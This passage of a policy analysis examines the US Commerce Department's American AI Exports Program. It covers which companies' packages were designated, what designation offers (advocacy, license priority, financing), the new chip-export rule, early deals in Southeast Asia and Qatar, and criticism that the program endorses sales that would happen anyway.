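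SpaceX's application could have taken longer than most because the company acquired the Grok models only in 2026, when it merged with xAI. Officials would have had to check whether the combined company met the ownership rule for model developers. Having many suppliers could also slow a review, but size alone would not convincingly explain a delay, since Nvidia's alliance reportedly passed.

Commerce may also have refused some of these companies. A refusal on security grounds seems unlikely for Google and SpaceX, because the Pentagon, which Commerce had to consult, had agreed to use their products on classified systems. The Pentagon could still have objected to a particular foreign sale, since a product that is safe in an American military network may be risky in a country with close ties to China.

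A refusal would be even stranger for Intel, because the Commerce Department would have rejected a company in which it held shares. The government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel through the department in August 2025, which makes the company closer to a national champion in the ordinary sense than most on the list. Its application could still have failed for a mundane reason, such as a missing layer.

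Competition for places can't explain a refusal because Commerce set no limit on the number of packages.

### Selling through other companies

A company may also earn money from the program without appearing on the list, because the rules require only the largest supplier in each layer to join the consortium.

Intel's processors, for example, work alongside Nvidia's chips in many AI servers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a foreign government buys 1,000 servers from Dell for $300,000 each, and each contains two Intel processors worth $5,000 apiece. Dell would receive $300 million, of which $10 million, or about 3 percent, would pay for Intel's processors. Dell would be the hardware supplier, and the package would not need to mention Intel.

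The cloud companies Oracle and CoreWeave both rent computing power to OpenAI, so a foreign ministry that buys OpenAI's one-company package may use their data centers without knowing it. Databricks could also benefit indirectly if one of Microsoft's packages includes Azure Databricks, the version of its service that Microsoft sells.

A company that expects its usual customers to sell its products abroad may have less reason to apply, since it can leave the paperwork to them. But it gives up some control, because the lead company chooses the suppliers and could, for example, replace Intel's processors with AMD's.

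### Waiting for a single deal

Some specialists may have been waiting for the on-demand round, which opened on November 30. It lets them wait until they have a likely buyer and then find partners only for the layers the buyer needs.

That would suit Cerebras, Qualcomm and Scale AI, which are each strongest in one layer. Scale AI's main business, data labeling, is part of the program's definition of the data layer. But to lead a standing consortium, Scale AI would have needed partners for hardware, models and probably security.

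Qualcomm may already have a suitable deal. In 2025, HUMAIN agreed to use Qualcomm's AI chips in data centers in Saudi Arabia, with a target of 200 megawatts. If part of that deal is still open, the two companies could base an on-demand application on it instead of designing a package for every market.

The on-demand route better explains why a specialist leads no package than why it appears in none. Cerebras or Scale AI could have joined another company's standing consortium with little effort, since the lead company handled the application. The rules do not appear to stop a partner in a standing consortium from applying later for its own deal.

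## What designation gives a company

Designation doesn't bring a contract, a loan or an export license, so a company missing from the list loses less than the phrase "national champion" suggests. In its April call, the International Trade Administration offered each designated package "one or more" of four kinds of help, and only when officials consider it in the American interest. The agency set no expiry date for a designation and no procedure for withdrawing one.

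### The four benefits

The first benefit is introductions and advocacy. A commercial officer at an American embassy might get Snowflake a meeting with a health ministry, and the ambassador might later raise the bid with the minister. This should help most when the buyer is a government and Chinese officials are lobbying it too. But Commerce does not promise to advocate in any particular way, and with 33 packages its officials will sometimes face a choice between them. If Amazon and Microsoft both bid for the same government cloud, officials could support one of them, or urge the ministry to buy American without favoring either.

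Commerce may also present the packages at the program's events. This is probably worth little to Microsoft, which has its own sales staff in most countries, but more to a company like Armada.

The third benefit is faster review of export licenses. The American AI Exports Program's website advertises "prioritized processing" at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that issues the licenses. The April call offers only "priority consideration" for licenses linked to a particular transaction, as far as law and procedure allow, and does not guarantee approval. Applicants had already flagged possible export-control problems, which should give reviewers a head start.

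Priority is also less useful when more companies have it. Suppose 100 license applications are waiting and officials decide ten a week. If ten applications have priority, they all get an answer in the first week, but if 60 have it, the last of them waits six weeks. AMD and Nvidia supply so many of the packages that a large share of American chip exports could get priority.

The fourth benefit is help with financing. Commerce passes a company's request to federal lenders, such as the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods. Applicants could ask for several kinds of support, including loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. Each lender still applies its own legal limits and lending standards, so it can refuse the request. A successful referral could matter more than an introduction. For example, if a guarantee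 lowered the interest rate on a $100 million loan from 9 to 6 percent, the buyer would save $3 million in the first year (the figures are invented). A Chinese competitor may well offer the buyer cheap state credit.

Commerce also kept the right to help American companies outside the program. If Google is not on the list, it can still ask an embassy for support. Designation mainly adds priority, because much of this help existed before the program. The April call's definition of US content comes from Commerce's eligibility rules for the export services it already sold.

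### Faster licensing and the new chip rule

On the day it published the list, Commerce also gave more exporters a reason to want a quick license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which chips end up with users the United States wants to exclude. The commerce secretary can add other countries.

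The bureau made an exception for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States. Morrison Foerster explains that the exception depends on who receives or uses the chips, and that the exporter must report the transaction. The lead companies are all American, but that alone does not exempt their sales. Amazon should not need a license under this requirement to send Nvidia chips to its own data center in Malaysia, but Dell needs one to sell servers with the same chips to a Malaysian ministry.

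Faster licensing is therefore most valuable for packages that deliver advanced hardware to foreign customers. Armada's portable data centers could be an example, if the customer buys them with advanced chips inside. OpenAI and Salesforce sell services they run themselves, so their packages gain little. The rule also gives foreign buyers a reason to rent from an American cloud company instead of owning the machines. Governments that want more independence from the United States may not welcome this.

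A second part of the rule applies worldwide. Exporters need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small data center by current standards. The bureau did not exempt designated packages, so a foreign partner that rented spare capacity to a Chinese company could create a licensing problem for the whole package.

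Faster licensing is of little use in many other markets because few exports to them need a license. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for chip licensing worldwide, would have made priority valuable almost everywhere, but the bureau formally withdrew it. The withdrawal changed little in practice because Commerce had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Even in the five countries, the value of priority will depend on how strict the reviewers are. On December 1, CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation on the new rules. If that leads to quick approvals for all exporters to Singapore, a place on the menu will save them little time. The bureau is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027,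 and could still change it.

### The first deals

The first deals linked to the program came from Trump's visit to the Philippines for a summit of Southeast Asian leaders. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Economic Deals for American Workers* (2026) announced them on November 18, two days after Commerce published the list.

*'Whoever wins SI wins'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Philippines and the United States agreed to work together on a sovereign cloud for the Philippines, with American technology supplied through the exports program. In Malaysia, an American consortium is to build a similar cloud for the government. In Brunei, Unified National Networks intends to award a contract for a data center worth nearly $1 billion, which American vendors will help build. The Philippine defense department also announced a $37 million contract with an American company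 and a $63 million project to modernize its own cloud, though it is less clear that these two belong to the program.

The White House put the trip's deals at more than $17 billion, but $12 billion of that was for Boeing aircraft. Stan noted that several of the technology items were intentions, negotiations or offers, and that the White House did not name every company. The White House did not identify the consortium in Malaysia, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether one of the 33 packages is involved.

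Designation is also unlikely to have produced these deals, because governments rarely agree on a national cloud in two days. The talks had probably begun well before November 16. The program itself could still have helped, since Commerce had been promoting it for a year.

Malaysia could be an early test of the licensing benefit. If an American company owns and runs the government's cloud, the exception in the chip rule probably covers the chips. If the Malaysian government owns the machines, the consortium will need a license, and priority in licensing could save it time.

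A much larger chip agreement followed on November 23. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a plan to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar.

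There is no sign that the Qatar agreement used a designated package. Commerce's announcement mentions neither the exports program nor any of its consortia, and describes the agreement as similar to earlier ones in the region. A designated consortium could still supply some of the chips or run one of the data centers. But Commerce promised export approvals directly to Qatar, a bigger concession on licensing than anything the program offers. A wealthy government with good access to Washington may not need a designated package.

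### Deals that companies would make anyway

In June, Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil argued in Just Security that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft, and warned against using it to approve deals industry would pursue anyway. The government gains nothing by endorsing a sale that a company would have made without help, and may spend officials' time and public credit on it.

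They wrote five months before the list came out, so their warning concerned the program's design. The list now allows a partial test of that warning, because enough is known, mostly from unconfirmed reports, to compare nine of the 33 packages with what the companies already sold.

| Package | What existed before | What the package may add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | Subscriptions to ChatGPT and Codex | Little beyond official support |
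| Salesforce | Its cloud, data software and AI agents | One combined offer for foreign governments |
| Armada, with Dell and Microsoft | Armada's data centers with Microsoft's local cloud | Dell's systems |
| AMD with HUMAIN (three packages) | Saudi data centers with AMD's chips | New markets or more capacity |
| AMD with Cohere | Cohere's models running on AMD's chips | Joint sales abroad |
| Amazon with five partners | Partners' software that already ran on Amazon's cloud | One offer covering all five layers |
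| Nvidia's alliance | Separate products from more than 50 companies | New combinations |

None of the nine clearly contains a new product. Amazon's package and Nvidia's alliance have the best case for being new, because a buyer would otherwise have to negotiate with many suppliers. That advantage depends on how far the companies have integrated their products and prices. OpenAI's package comes closest to being an existing service with a new label.

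The other 24 packages could be more original, but the 90-day application window left companies little time to invent anything.

Selling existing products is only weak support for the criticism, however, because the test is whether the sale depended on the government's help. If a ministry is about to sign with Huawei but buys a year-old Salesforce product after a visit from the American ambassador, the program has made a difference. The sale of a brand-new product would not show that the program had made a difference if the ministry had already decided to buy it.

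HUMAIN was already planning its Saudi expansion with AMD and Cisco in August, before Commerce had made any designations. If the administration later counts that expansion as a success for the program, it will be making the mistake Winter-Levy and Tawil warned about. Faster licenses might still bring the project forward by some months, but that would be a smaller achievement.

Commerce built a partial safeguard into the selection rules by favoring markets where American officials could sway a buyer away from Chinese technology. Applicants also had to identify their foreign competitors in each target market, so officials already have some of the evidence they would need to show that a sale was in doubt. For each deal, they could publish who else was bidding and what the government did to help, but they are not required to, and the first announcements from Southeast Asia did not name all the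 sellers.

### The administration's case

William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, argued in a March Commerce Department statement that continued American leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies. *American AI Exports Program* (2025), a public comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the program as a way to secure the American lead over China.

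A government that builds its tax system on one company's cloud will find it expensive to leave, so an early sale can shape its choices for a decade. A company considers only its own profit from that sale and may neglect a small or difficult country where Washington badly wants to keep Huawei out. Official support could then produce a sale that the market would not. The case for support is much weaker for large customers that American companies were already competing to serve.

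Sales support also can't remove every reason for a foreign government to hesitate. *America's AI Export Strategy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, credits the administration with creating the program but warns that it will lose deals if it dismisses other countries' right to regulate and tax technology companies. An ambassador may achieve little by promoting Microsoft's cloud while also attacking the host country's digital tax.

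### Large companies and small ones

Designation also arguably favors companies that are already powerful. Most of the known leaders are large, and the rules made it hard for a specialist to lead a standing consortium. Commerce did not reimburse application costs, which are trivial for Amazon but could matter to a start-up.

Commerce set no limit on the number of packages and no minimum size for a consortium. Armada leads a package, and Liquid AI, a small model developer, is reportedly a supplier in one of AMD's packages. An embassy's help may even be worth more to such companies than to Microsoft, which can get a meeting with most ministers without it.

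This answers only part of the objection, because officials have limited time even though the menu has unlimited places. A trade official with an hour to spend with a foreign buyer will probably start with familiar names. Small companies would benefit if officials reserved some time for packages whose leaders lack a large sales force abroad.

### The on-demand round

The on-demand round, which opened on November 30, is easier for smaller companies to join because, as IANS reported, a group has to cover only the layers in its deal. For example, if a Philippine bank already had its own servers and wanted an AI system to detect fraud, a model developer and a security company could apply without finding a hardware partner.

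This round could also address the criticism from Winter-Levy and Tawil better than the first one did. When there is a known buyer, officials can ask which competitors are bidding and what is holding up the sale, but they have to guess at both for a standing package, which may have no buyer.

The companies best prepared to apply are those whose deals are nearly complete, and those deals need the least help. A company that expects to sign in a week still has reason to seek an official endorsement, since it might speed up a license and would look good in the announcement. To avoid endorsing such deals, Commerce would have to turn away some sound proposals because they were likely to succeed anyway, which would be difficult for an agency that also wants to announce sales.
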